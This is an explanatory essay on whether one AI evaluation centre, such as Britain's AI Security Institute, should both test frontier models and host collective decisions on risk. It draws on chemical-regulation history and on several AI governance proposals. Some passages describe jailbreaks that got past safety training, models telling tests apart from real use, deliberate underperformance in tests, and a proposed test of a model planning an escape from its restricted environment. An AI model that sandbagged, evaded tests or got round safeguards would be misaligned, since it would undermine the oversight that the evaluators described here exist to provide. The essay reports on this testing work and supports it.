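# Can one AI evaluation centre both research safety and host collective decisions on risk?

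## What an evaluation centre does and what it means to decide on risk together

An AI evaluation centre tests the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems and the strength of their safeguards, and researches how to test them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Such centres work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

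A test result does not settle whether a company should release a model, or on what terms. Some people want government, industry, civil society and the public to decide these questions together at the testing centre. The centre would then be a hub, meaning one organisation that houses both the testing and the procedure for deciding which risks to accept.

### What the testers do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded AISI, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. They are not pass/fail tests.

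A capability test measures what a model can do. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimate would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

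A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on standard benchmarks, so capability tests alone would not have revealed the change.

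Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. To test them, experts pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets round the refusal. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards with a publicly known jailbreak, and more than 7 hours to defeat the other's by inventing a new one. In every system they had tried by then, AISI's testers had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Hours of expert effort are a rough measure, because a novice would take far longer and the test does not check whether the model's answers are accurate.

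All of this is more useful before a model is released. Pre-deployment access, meaning that a tester can use the model before release, gives the developer time to fix what the tester finds. After release a fix is disruptive, because many other products may already run on the model. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a fix may be impossible, since the developer no longer controls the copies. Access also lets outsiders check what a developer claims about its own tests. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was nearly right when he claimed in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. Two months earlier, his own government's progress report *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) had noted that the non-profit ARC Evals (now METR) had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic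 on evaluating their systems before release. No government had the staff to do the same.

Early access also has limits, because nobody can try every use in advance. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean result harder to trust. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform in a test when prompted to, but it had not seen any model do so unprompted.

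### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk decision is a choice about which risks to accept, who bears them and what someone must do about them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In that scheme, "risk evaluation" means comparing the risk with set criteria and judging whether it is acceptable. An "AI evaluation" of the kind AISI runs belongs to the stage before, analysis, so an evaluation centre need not do any risk evaluation.

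Two people can accept every number AISI published on the simulated network attack and still disagree about whether Anthropic should offer the model to everyone, to vetted security firms, or to nobody. More test runs will not settle their disagreement, because one cares most about helping defenders find holes in their software, while the other is thinking of small companies with poor security, which would face the attacks and had no say in the release.

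They disagree about risk tolerance, the level of risk above which an activity is unacceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a long-term aim of stating this level as probability multiplied by severity, as other industries with consequences for society do. But two risks can have the same product and still differ in how acceptable people find them. If one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing £10 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing £1 trillion, the expected loss is £100 million a year in both cases. Many people would accept the first risk and refuse the second, and laboratory research cannot show that they are wrong.

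In practice, assessing risk and deciding on it overlap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning an assessment already involves choosing which impacts to emphasise, whom to involve and how much risk counts as acceptable. A centre that spends its budget on weapons and none on emotional dependence has ranked those harms before it runs a test. The choice of baseline also matters. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. By that measure, each risky release by a competitor makes the next one easier to justify.

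At present developers make most of these choices themselves. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Of the twelve developers in the review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), none documents a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. (The scores are for what companies put in their frameworks. A firm may consult people and not write it down.)

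Few who write on the subject defend this arrangement in principle. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and developers should hold public consultations in the meantime. Experts lean the same way, though less firmly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51 to 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. A third party could be a regulator, a standards committee or a jury of citizens, so the survey counts against leaving the choice to developers but does not show who should make it instead.

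### Four degrees of public power

Collective decision-making is a procedure in which people beyond the developer and the tester have a stated influence on a risk decision. People use the term loosely for four quite different powers. The table applies them to one case, where a tester has found a dangerous capability, the developer wants to release the model anyway, and the public objects.

| Power of the public | What the decider owes | What happens to the release |
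|---|---|---|
| Being informed | To publish the finding | It goes ahead; people can protest or lobby |
| Being consulted | To ask for views before deciding | It goes ahead if the decider still wants it, and nobody has to explain why |
| Advising, with a duty on the decider to reply | To answer the advice in public, with reasons | It can go ahead, but critics have the reasons in hand and can attack them |
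| Binding the decider | To carry out the outcome | It does not go ahead |

Being informed does not in itself give people influence, though they can do little without it. The duty to reply makes a considerable difference, because a minister or chief executive who could otherwise ignore a consultation has to defend a written refusal. Binding power also shifts responsibility to the panel, which has to answer for a verdict that stops a release or permits one that goes badly.

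*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a similar ladder, on which a democratic process may inform a decision, specify it or make it binding. Two further rungs concern what triggers a binding process and who governs the system as a whole. On the first rung the public informs the decider, which is consultation in the table above, and there is no separate rung for a duty to reply. In the paper, an organisation can be on different rungs for different decisions, and this also applies to an evaluation centre. A centre might let a citizens' panel bind it on which harms to study but only consult the same panel about release.

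A panel's power is also separate from the quality of its discussion. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants receive evidence, question experts and give reasons before they conclude. A panel can deliberate well with any of these powers or with none, so even good deliberation may have no effect.

### The UK taskforce and three meanings of "hub"

The British body that became AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. (Foundation models are large AI models that serve many different tasks.) *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* included safety in the brief, but the stated purpose was to give the country its own AI capability and spread the technology's use. In June, the government named the tech investor Ian Hogarth as chair and made safety research a key focus for the months before a summit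 that autumn. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which announced these changes, also reported that AI companies had committed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The department had employed one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. The taskforce now had a small team and an advisory board that included academic AI researchers and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The UK government argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". It also brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, on secondment to help design tests of social effects. That same year Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made his own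 proposal for what such a body should do.

On 2 November 2023, at the close of the summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak promised that it would "act as a global hub on AI safety". The founding paper applied the word to the UK itself, which was to become the hub for safety research. Neither text explains the term, and a hub for AI risk can mean at least three things.

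An evaluation centre can gather information. The UK government wanted the institute to act as a trusted intermediary because competition law and trade secrets limit what companies can tell one another. It also wanted the institute to share its findings with regulators, other countries and the public where it safely could.

As a hub, the institute was also meant to bring together outside researchers and experts. The paper mentions "platforms to solicit collective input and participation in model training and risk assessment" as a possible example of a technical tool the institute might one day build. This is the closest the founders came to collective decision-making.

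A hub can also be a body that makes decisions. The government ruled this out for the institute, which was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Much of the disagreement over the idea comes from confusing these meanings. Someone who proposes a hub for decisions about AI risk may mean a forum for discussion, while a listener imagines a licensing authority and objects that nobody elected the testers. That objection is serious if the centre can block a product, but it doesn't apply if the centre only provides the room and the test results. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a centre's success at getting rival companies to talk as evidence that it should rule on what they sell. A centre can also host a procedure whose outcome goes to a regulator or a parliament for decision.

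### Five questions for any such body

Asking who sets the questions, who runs the tests, who pays and grants access, how the public takes part, and who decides is a better guide to what an institution does than its name or mission statement. The UK plan of November 2023 shows how these roles can be spread across different bodies.

The institute set its own questions, with input from expert communities. It named four areas: capabilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control. Choosing the questions already gives a centre a good deal of influence, because it finds only what it looks for.

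The institute's own staff and outside partners did the testing, in addition to whatever developers did themselves. The government argued that the state had to run tests related to national security because they require very sensitive knowledge.

Taxpayers funded the institute, and the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of spending each year to the end of the decade if the need continued. Companies supplied their models voluntarily, as Bracknell News reported at the time, although Sunak thought that "binding requirements" would probably have to follow. Ministers could therefore halt the work by cutting the budget, and developers could do so by withholding a model.

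The public had few ways to take part. The institute might support a process for reporting harms and might build those platforms for collective input. Otherwise, people had to go through the ordinary route of ministers who answer to Parliament. On the scale of four powers, the public was informed and might be consulted.

Developers still decided whether to release a model, and ministers and Parliament still decided whether to make law about it.

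## Arguments for joining testing and decision-making, and for keeping them apart

Under the UK's 2023 plan, the people who tested AI models had no say in whether the models were released. American regulators of toxic chemicals had argued about the same division of labour decades earlier. Two reports from their field contain much of the reasoning relevant to AI evaluation centres.

### Should a separate body assess the risk?

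By the early 1980s, critics had challenged US government decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry body, wanted a central panel of scientists to take over the assessment of risk from the regulators, and a bill in Congress proposed much the same. Congress ordered a study. A committee with members from universities, industry and a trade union delivered it as the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). (The Council is the working arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.)

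The National Academies' 1983 committee wanted officials to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and what it called risk management, which meant choosing a policy based on the assessment and on economic, social and political concerns. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate body.

Its reasons came from a comparison of four agencies in *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same National Academies report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, relied on a separate research institute in the early 1970s and later did its own assessments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used its own staff for some substances and outside panels for others. No arrangement produced clearly better assessments than the rest. Where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations, the committee saw less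 contact between them and more delay.

Separating testing from decision-making also does not remove policy from the science. An assessor who knows only what high doses of a chemical do has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low doses, and a cautious choice makes the chemical look more dangerous. If the assessor moves to a new organisation, that organisation has to make the same choice and answer for it politically.

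AI testers face similar choices. To measure how long a hacking task models could complete on their own, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Even with this cap, the newest models succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would have been too high to calculate the measure reliably. A tester who sets a low cap will therefore find less danger than one who sets a high cap, and somebody has to judge which cap is closer to the number of tokens a real attacker could use.

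The committee's members admitted that their evidence was limited. They had few data and no accepted criteria for comparing agencies, so they relied on their own experience. Their survey showed that nobody had found a superior structure, but this does not establish that structure makes no difference.

Instead of a new organisation, the National Academies' 1983 committee recommended that agencies publish a written risk assessment before they decide anything, and have outside scientists review it. Agencies would not have to follow the reviewers' criticism, but they should discuss any important points in public.

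### Deliberation before and during the analysis

Thirteen years later, a second committee wrote the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996). The committee still thought that distinguishing risk assessment from risk management helped shield scientists from political pressure, but it objected to a rigid sequence in which experts finish their analysis before showing it to the people who have to live with the result. It proposed several rounds in which deliberation frames the analysis and the analysis then informs further deliberation.

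A hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, was one of their examples of how the sequence fails. Test burns were meant to reduce uncertainty about the risk, but they only increased the controversy. Some opponents thought that approving an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. Others suspected that by the time the results came in, too much money would have been spent on construction and testing for the government to refuse. Better emissions data could not have resolved either worry. AI developers also spend heavily before a model reaches outside testers, so the fear about sunk costs applies to them too.

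In a more successful case, the Environmental Protection Agency invited the interested parties in 1992 to negotiate limits on the by-products of chlorine in drinking water. A technical committee analysed the risks for them. The negotiators soon found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water in different regions to tell how much disinfection was necessary. They agreed on a provisional limit and a rule that made large water suppliers collect the missing data. The discussion therefore changed what research was done, and they planned to use the results to reconsider the limit a few years later. But the National Academies' 1996 committee reports that opponents overturned the group's conclusions in the wider political system.

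The 1996 committee argued for contact between scientists and affected people at every stage. That contact can take place between two organisations as well as within one, so the committee's report supports a single centre only if distance between organisations makes contact harder. The 1983 committee had seen some evidence that it does.

### Boundary organisations and honest brokers

In a 2001 article, the political scientist David Guston set out a theory of what he called boundary organisations, which sit between science and politics and have three features. They produce things that both sides can use, such as an agreed test or a joint report. They involve people from both sides, along with staff who mediate between them. They also answer separately to scientists and politicians, each of whom can hold them to their own standards.

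In Guston's account, this double accountability keeps the organisation stable. It loses scientists' support if it slants its findings to please a minister, and ministers' support if it ignores what they need to know. An AI centre might work this way if its testers answered to scientific peers and its public panel answered to the public. But it would also depend on developers to supply the models. Developers who do so voluntarily can stop if the centre displeases them, and Guston's two-sided theory includes nothing to offset that power.

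Roger Pielke Jr., also a political scientist, described four roles an expert can play in a political choice in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes results and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke thought the first two roles adequate when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to survive. The release of a frontier model meets neither condition. He also warned against "stealth" advocacy, in which experts promote a political choice while claiming only to report the science.

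AISI acts as an arbiter when it reports how often a model completed a simulated attack. It would be an advocate if it urged the developer to hold the model back. To act as an honest broker, it would have to compare general release, release to vetted security firms and delay, and describe what each would mean for defenders and likely victims. A public panel needs this comparison, so a centre can host a panel and remain an honest broker. That would be much harder if the centre also made the decision, because people would suspect its staff of slanting the options towards the one they had already picked.

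### The case for joining

Supporters of a hub want the public present when the centre chooses its tests, because that choice already ranks some harms above others. The National Academies' 1996 report gives the example of drunk driving research, where a study of drivers' behaviour can be scientifically flawless and still draw attention away from badly designed cars and roads. People outside the field sometimes notice what the experts have left out. The FDA was reluctant to speed up trials of new AIDS drugs until activists and doctors joined the discussion. It then accepted that some of its assumptions about other drugs did not fit the epidemic, and agreed to faster procedures.

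Participants in the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024, gave similar reasons in the case of AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports their view that safety depends at least as much on the whole system and its use as on the model. The paper mentions speech-to-text software that medical staff use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that it had added racial commentary and imaginary treatments to patients' records. Doctors and patients are more likely to catch such errors than a laboratory that tests whether a model will help with weapons. The participants also concluded that the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part in safety work.

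These are good reasons to let the public influence the research agenda, but weaker reasons to include it when scientists check the results. OSHA appointed advisory committees whose members were supposed to represent interested groups, and some reviewed risk assessments. The National Academies' 1983 committee found that these reviews usually became policy debates rather than evaluations of the science. A hub would therefore need separate procedures, with different people, for choosing the questions and checking the answers.

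The need for secrecy is another argument for joining testing and decision-making. A panel judging whether a model is too dangerous to release needs the testers' findings, some of which could help an attacker. Testers can brief a panel inside the centre in confidence, whereas an outside panel may get only a short public summary.

Tiered disclosure is one way to manage this without a hub. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants favoured giving the broad findings to the public and the detailed scenarios and figures to trusted technical bodies. They thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. For most decisions about release, a panel needs to know how often an attack works, against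 what defences, and who would suffer, but has little use for the attack code. Without the full results, however, the panel has to trust the testers' summary. A few members with security clearance could check the summary against those results, though everyone else would have to trust those members.

The strongest practical argument for joining the two is speed. If a panel starts work only after the testers finish, it may end up discussing a model that the developer has already replaced. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that the next two models AISI tested exceeded that trend significantly.

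One answer is to hold the discussion earlier. The National Academies' 1996 committee accepted that nobody could deliberate at length over each of the thousands of permits that agencies issue. It suggested that a broad group deliberate over the general procedure, which officials would then apply to each case, subject to appeal and regular public review. It thought partial routines could also work for power plants and hazardous waste facilities, where each decision affects many people but resembles earlier ones. Frontier model releases are similar in some ways. A panel could decide in advance how much risk to tolerate and set the conditions for release, and testers could report on each new model within days of finishing their tests.

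The panel would not have to meet for every release, which weakens the argument for a shared building. It would still need regular contact with the testers, because a risk tolerance is useless if nobody can measure the quantity it limits. Its rules may also fail to cover an unforeseen capability. Participants in the 2026 workshop generally agreed that fixed dates alone are not enough for revising risk models, and that the models also need revision when the evidence changes substantially, for example after a new kind of attack or the release of a much stronger model. The panel's rules would need revision in the same circumstances.

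### The case against joining

Once a test result can stop a product, many people have a reason to pressure the testers. The developer will want a mild report, as will a minister who has promised growth, while campaigners may want an alarming one. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, is the standard cautionary example of conflicting duties. The European Union has kept assessment and decision-making apart in food, where the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks and other institutions decide what to do about them.

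The National Academies' 1983 committee warned that if people believe political or economic considerations shaped the science, the assessment can lose credibility and the decision can lose legitimacy, even if the belief is wrong. But when the committee looked for a link between such influence and how far assessment was administratively separated from decision-making, it found no clear evidence of one.

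The record of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, also suggests that separating assessment from decision-making is not enough to prevent political pressure. The IPCC has no regulatory power, but its reports depend on consensus, and participants in the 2026 workshop noted that this had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar body for AI to face the same pressure from developers and from states competing over the technology. Publishing the assessment before the decision gives some protection in either arrangement, because any later changes are visible.

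A hub would also put the testers' access to models at risk. If a developer submits a model voluntarily and the centre's panel blocks it, the developer has a reason to withhold the next one. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. They said it was created because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to the regulator. They wanted a similar third party for AI, independent of both government and industry.

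Legal powers to demand access to models would largely remove this objection. Without them, the objection is serious, but leaving the decision to another body does not fully resolve it, because a centre that only tests can still be tempted to soften a report to get access to the next model.

A related conflict arises when testers help developers. Jackson and colleagues report that one organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. If a centre found a weakness in a model's safeguards, advised the developer on the repair, and then hosted the panel that decided whether the repair was good enough, the staff who briefed the panel would be judging their own advice.

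Opponents of a hub also fear that people who dislike a decision will stop trusting the science behind it. If a panel at AISI approved a model that later caused a disaster, people would probably lose trust in AISI's test results as well as in the panel. But keeping people out of decisions can also destroy trust. By 1996, the US government had spent billions of dollars studying the risk of leaks from nuclear waste repositories, with much of the recent work on a proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Many objected that a state with no nuclear power plants should not have to take the nation's nuclear waste, and the risk studies did not address that objection.

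It is hard to say which effect is larger. The National Academies' 1996 committee conceded that little was known systematically about what works in public participation, partly because agencies rarely reported the results of their own attempts. Many of the committee's own examples had not been carefully evaluated either. The committee did observe that the public had generally trusted the institutions responsible for airline, food and drug safety, although few people understood the technology. Participation seems to matter most where people already dispute a decision's fairness or purpose, and people are starting to dispute decisions about frontier AI in this way, if they don't already.

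A testing centre may also be a poor place for public decision-making because much of its work is secret. Staff who handle information about biological weapons need locked rooms and security clearances, while a public procedure needs open meetings and papers that anyone can read. A centre could keep the two separate, but the public part would then have about the same access to the secret work as an outside body.

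The participants in the Columbia Convening would go further and spread the work among many organisations. They argued that open models and open safety tools let independent people check developers' claims and give different cultures a say in what counts as safe. They also complained of a shortage of tests in languages other than English, which a single national centre is unlikely to fix alone. The group had reasons to favour openness, since Mozilla co-hosted and co-funded the meeting and the paper's contributors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or distribute open models. But the argument about checking does not depend on their motives, because if one centre runs the tests, briefs the panel and holds all the confidential evidence, outsiders have little evidence with which to check its findings.

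### Broad participation and operational effectiveness

Jackson and colleagues describe a likely trade-off in the design of any oversight body. Broad participation can make it more legitimate, but also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist body can act more easily, but may struggle to win trust or obtain the information it needs. Difficulty obtaining information would weaken the case for a purely technical centre, because access to information is supposed to be one of its advantages. They suggest matching the arrangement to the type of decision and recommend no single model.

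These are the views of 22 experts and the paper's contributors, who did not test the trade-off. They considered only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, where speed and secrecy matter more than for, say, the effect of chatbots on children.

The 1996 committee had discussed the same worry in more detail, listing three objections to wider participation: it costs money, it lets people without training confuse technical discussions, and it gives anyone who gains from delay an excuse to ask for more study. The committee accepted that all three could happen but replied, in the National Academies' chapter on putting the approach into practice, that the narrow approach had been slow and expensive too. Parties whose concerns had been left out went to court and attacked the technical analysis, even when their real complaint was about the procedure or a risk nobody had studied.

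That reply is convincing for a waste site, which will stand for decades and which neighbours can challenge in court, but less convincing for a software release that takes effect in an afternoon. A developer that loses three months to a dispute may fall behind a competitor, while one that wants no restrictions can gain from delay if releases continue in the meantime. Companies therefore have an incentive to help the panel finish if the model stays unreleased during the talks, but to ask for further research if it is already on sale.

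### From a test result to a decision

A calculation with mostly invented numbers shows where testing can no longer settle the matter. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, and if they are independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The other figures here are assumptions. They are that criminals use the model for 200 real attacks a year, that they succeed as often as it did in the simulation (30% of the time), and that 1 successful attack in 100 causes serious harm, such as closing a hospital's emergency department. The expected number of serious harms is then 200 × 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.6 a year. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval and compares the results with two possible tolerances, one serious harm every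 ten years (0.1 a year) and one every year.

| Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Serious harms a year | Above a tolerance of 0.1? | Above a tolerance of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (low end) | 13 | 0.13 | Yes | No |
| 30% (observed) | 60 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 65.2% (high end) | 130 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the testers can stop, because the estimated harm exceeds it at every success rate in the interval. With a tolerance of 1, they need more runs, because the estimated harm is above 1 at some rates in the interval and below 1 at others. If the model succeeded in 9 of 30 runs, the interval would shrink to roughly 15 to 49 per cent, and the highest estimate of harm would fall just below 1 a year.

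All of this assumes that the simulation predicts real attacks, which it may not. The simulated network had no active defenders and the attacker started with a foothold inside, which suggests that 30 per cent is too high. But real criminals can combine several models, add their own skill and change tactics when something fails. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a general gap between AI evaluations, which need controlled, repeatable conditions, and risk estimates, which have to allow for opponents who adapt.

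The invented figures affect the result as much as the measured one. If only 1 successful attack in 1,000 did serious harm, the expected figure would be 0.06 a year, which is below both tolerances. The centre could not estimate that share from further runs on the simulated network. It would need incident records and information from people who defend real networks.

Even if all three numbers were known exactly, a hospital might still insist on the tolerance of 0.1, while a security firm that uses the model to find holes in its clients' software might accept 1. Running more tests would not resolve this disagreement.

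## Designs proposed for AI and who would hold which role

If more testing cannot settle how much risk to accept, some person or institution must decide. Seven proposals from 2023 to 2026 divide the work of testing and deciding in different ways. No legislature has enacted any of them, though parts of some have come about. Most authors had a stake in the result, because the new arrangement would check their own company or bring their organisation work.

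### A small taskforce or a large laboratory

In July 2023, soon after Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a plan for it in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* He ranked possible tasks from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, which he considered nice to have. The taskforce was going to test Anthropic's models, but Clark wrote the essay on paternity leave and presented it as a personal view.

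His top priority, P0, was for staff to be able to put any request to any frontier model, so that they could check companies' claims themselves. He thought about 90 per cent of the work would require only an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Staff would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only where no API existed, for example after a leak. He also imagined the government telling a company that it could release a model only if official experts had first tested it for a particular misuse. The government had no such power, and he did not explain how it would get it.

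At P1 he put tests for misuse and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He wanted the taskforce to concentrate on misuse that officials can judge better than companies, for instance because they can compare a model's answers with classified information. His example of a misalignment test was to ask a model how it could break out of the restricted environment it runs in and look for signs that it was answering worse than it could. He admitted the example might turn out to be wrong.

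Clark ranked tests of effects on society, such as bias, lower, at P2, because universities, think tanks and companies were already working on them. He also ranked ideas for regulation P2, reasoning that a body that can measure a property is better placed to regulate it, but that proposing regulations makes enemies inside government. He gave the same rank to a six-monthly summary of the field, warning that policy bodies spend too much time producing documents. He ranked grants last because he thought they make the giver feel effective and can waste a lot of money.

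His list of 15 to 20 staff consists mostly of engineers and researchers. It includes one communications professional and nobody to organise public participation. He conceded that he might have overemphasised technical skills. But he expected companies to lobby the taskforce hard, and he thought officials who could not run their own tests would end up believing whatever the industry's engineers told them. Technical staff were his main defence against capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it is meant to check.

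At the end of the essay he hoped for a "public option" for superintelligence. He meant that the public, academics and governments would have more leverage over decisions that a few companies were making alone, not that the state would run AI. He thought the first step was for governments to learn to test models. This is a sensible first step, since a government that cannot check a company's claims is in a poor position to bargain with it. However, the plan includes no further steps. It gives the government more leverage, and people outside government would benefit only as far as ministers chose to use it for them.

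Much of the plan came about, though not necessarily because of the essay, since AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access a month before it. The AI Safety Institute that replaced the taskforce tests for misuse and loss of control, and its founders ranked effects on society higher than Clark had. But the government gave it no power to make a release conditional on a test.

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, proposed a much larger body. This national laboratory, with the working name Sentinel, would combine research and regulation from the start. The institute argued that AI changes too fast and scientists understand it too poorly for anyone to write lasting rules, so a regulator would have to keep doing research. Sentinel would become the technical core of a British regulator and, within about five years, of an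 international one.

Sentinel's scientists would decide which tests to run and keep some of them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. The state would fund the laboratory. As a guide to the cost, the think tank cited the AI company DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google, about £1 billion a year, and said no funding would be better than too little. The taskforce had started with £100 million. Companies might hand over their code voluntarily at first and by law later. Member countries could also require Sentinel's tests before a company supplied powerful models to their governments.

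The think tank expected Britain to gain influence over international rules and an export market in AI auditing. Its proposal included legal, economic and philosophical experts but no procedure for the public to take part. The think tank wanted a technical leader, such as the head of a frontier AI company, with as much freedom from bureaucracy as possible. That would help the organisation recruit and act quickly, but it would also put a former industry executive in charge of a regulator with few procedural checks, which makes it easier for industry to capture the regulator. The AI Safety Institute resembles the research half of Sentinel, and the government deliberately left out the regulatory half.

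### Outside evaluators, and who pays them

Both of those plans relied on a state body with its own testers. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) started instead from existing outside evaluators. They listed six as of September 2023, including the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, and the think tank RAND. They thought the evaluators working with frontier developers looked only at extreme risks and neglected others that could also affect whole societies, such as damage to financial systems or widespread human rights violations.

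They saw coordination as the main problem. Evaluators, developers and regulators all had to deal with one another separately, which led to gaps and made it hard to share knowledge. In an invented example, five developers, six evaluators and four regulators would need 74 separate relationships between the groups, but only 15 if each dealt with a single intermediary. The intermediary would be an international consortium of developers and evaluators. It would rank the evaluations most worth doing, assign them to suitable evaluators and accredit those who did them. It could also coordinate everyone's response when an evaluator found something dangerous.

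An intermediary simplifies communication but does not remove conflicts of interest. Developers would belong to the organisation that accredits their testers. Evaluators would also benefit, and one contributor to the paper worked at Apollo Research, which is on the paper's list. The public is not among the groups the consortium would bring together. Its founders would also have had to find the money, since the paper's plan ends with seeking funding and then creating the organisation.

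In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for American law, that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. It wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, much as the consortium would have accredited them.

The framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Each would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator. The law would set the main questions: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, use its most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's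 risk estimate. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the government or a common industry fund could pay them. In October 2026 the company began circulating a draft bill based on the framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator paid this way may still be lenient to win the next contract.

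Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a different proposal in September, that every frontier company should let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which carried an Associated Press report, Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. Amodei saw this as the part he could carry out at Anthropic alone in a larger plan to slow AI development. The rest of the plan needed agreement among companies and governments.

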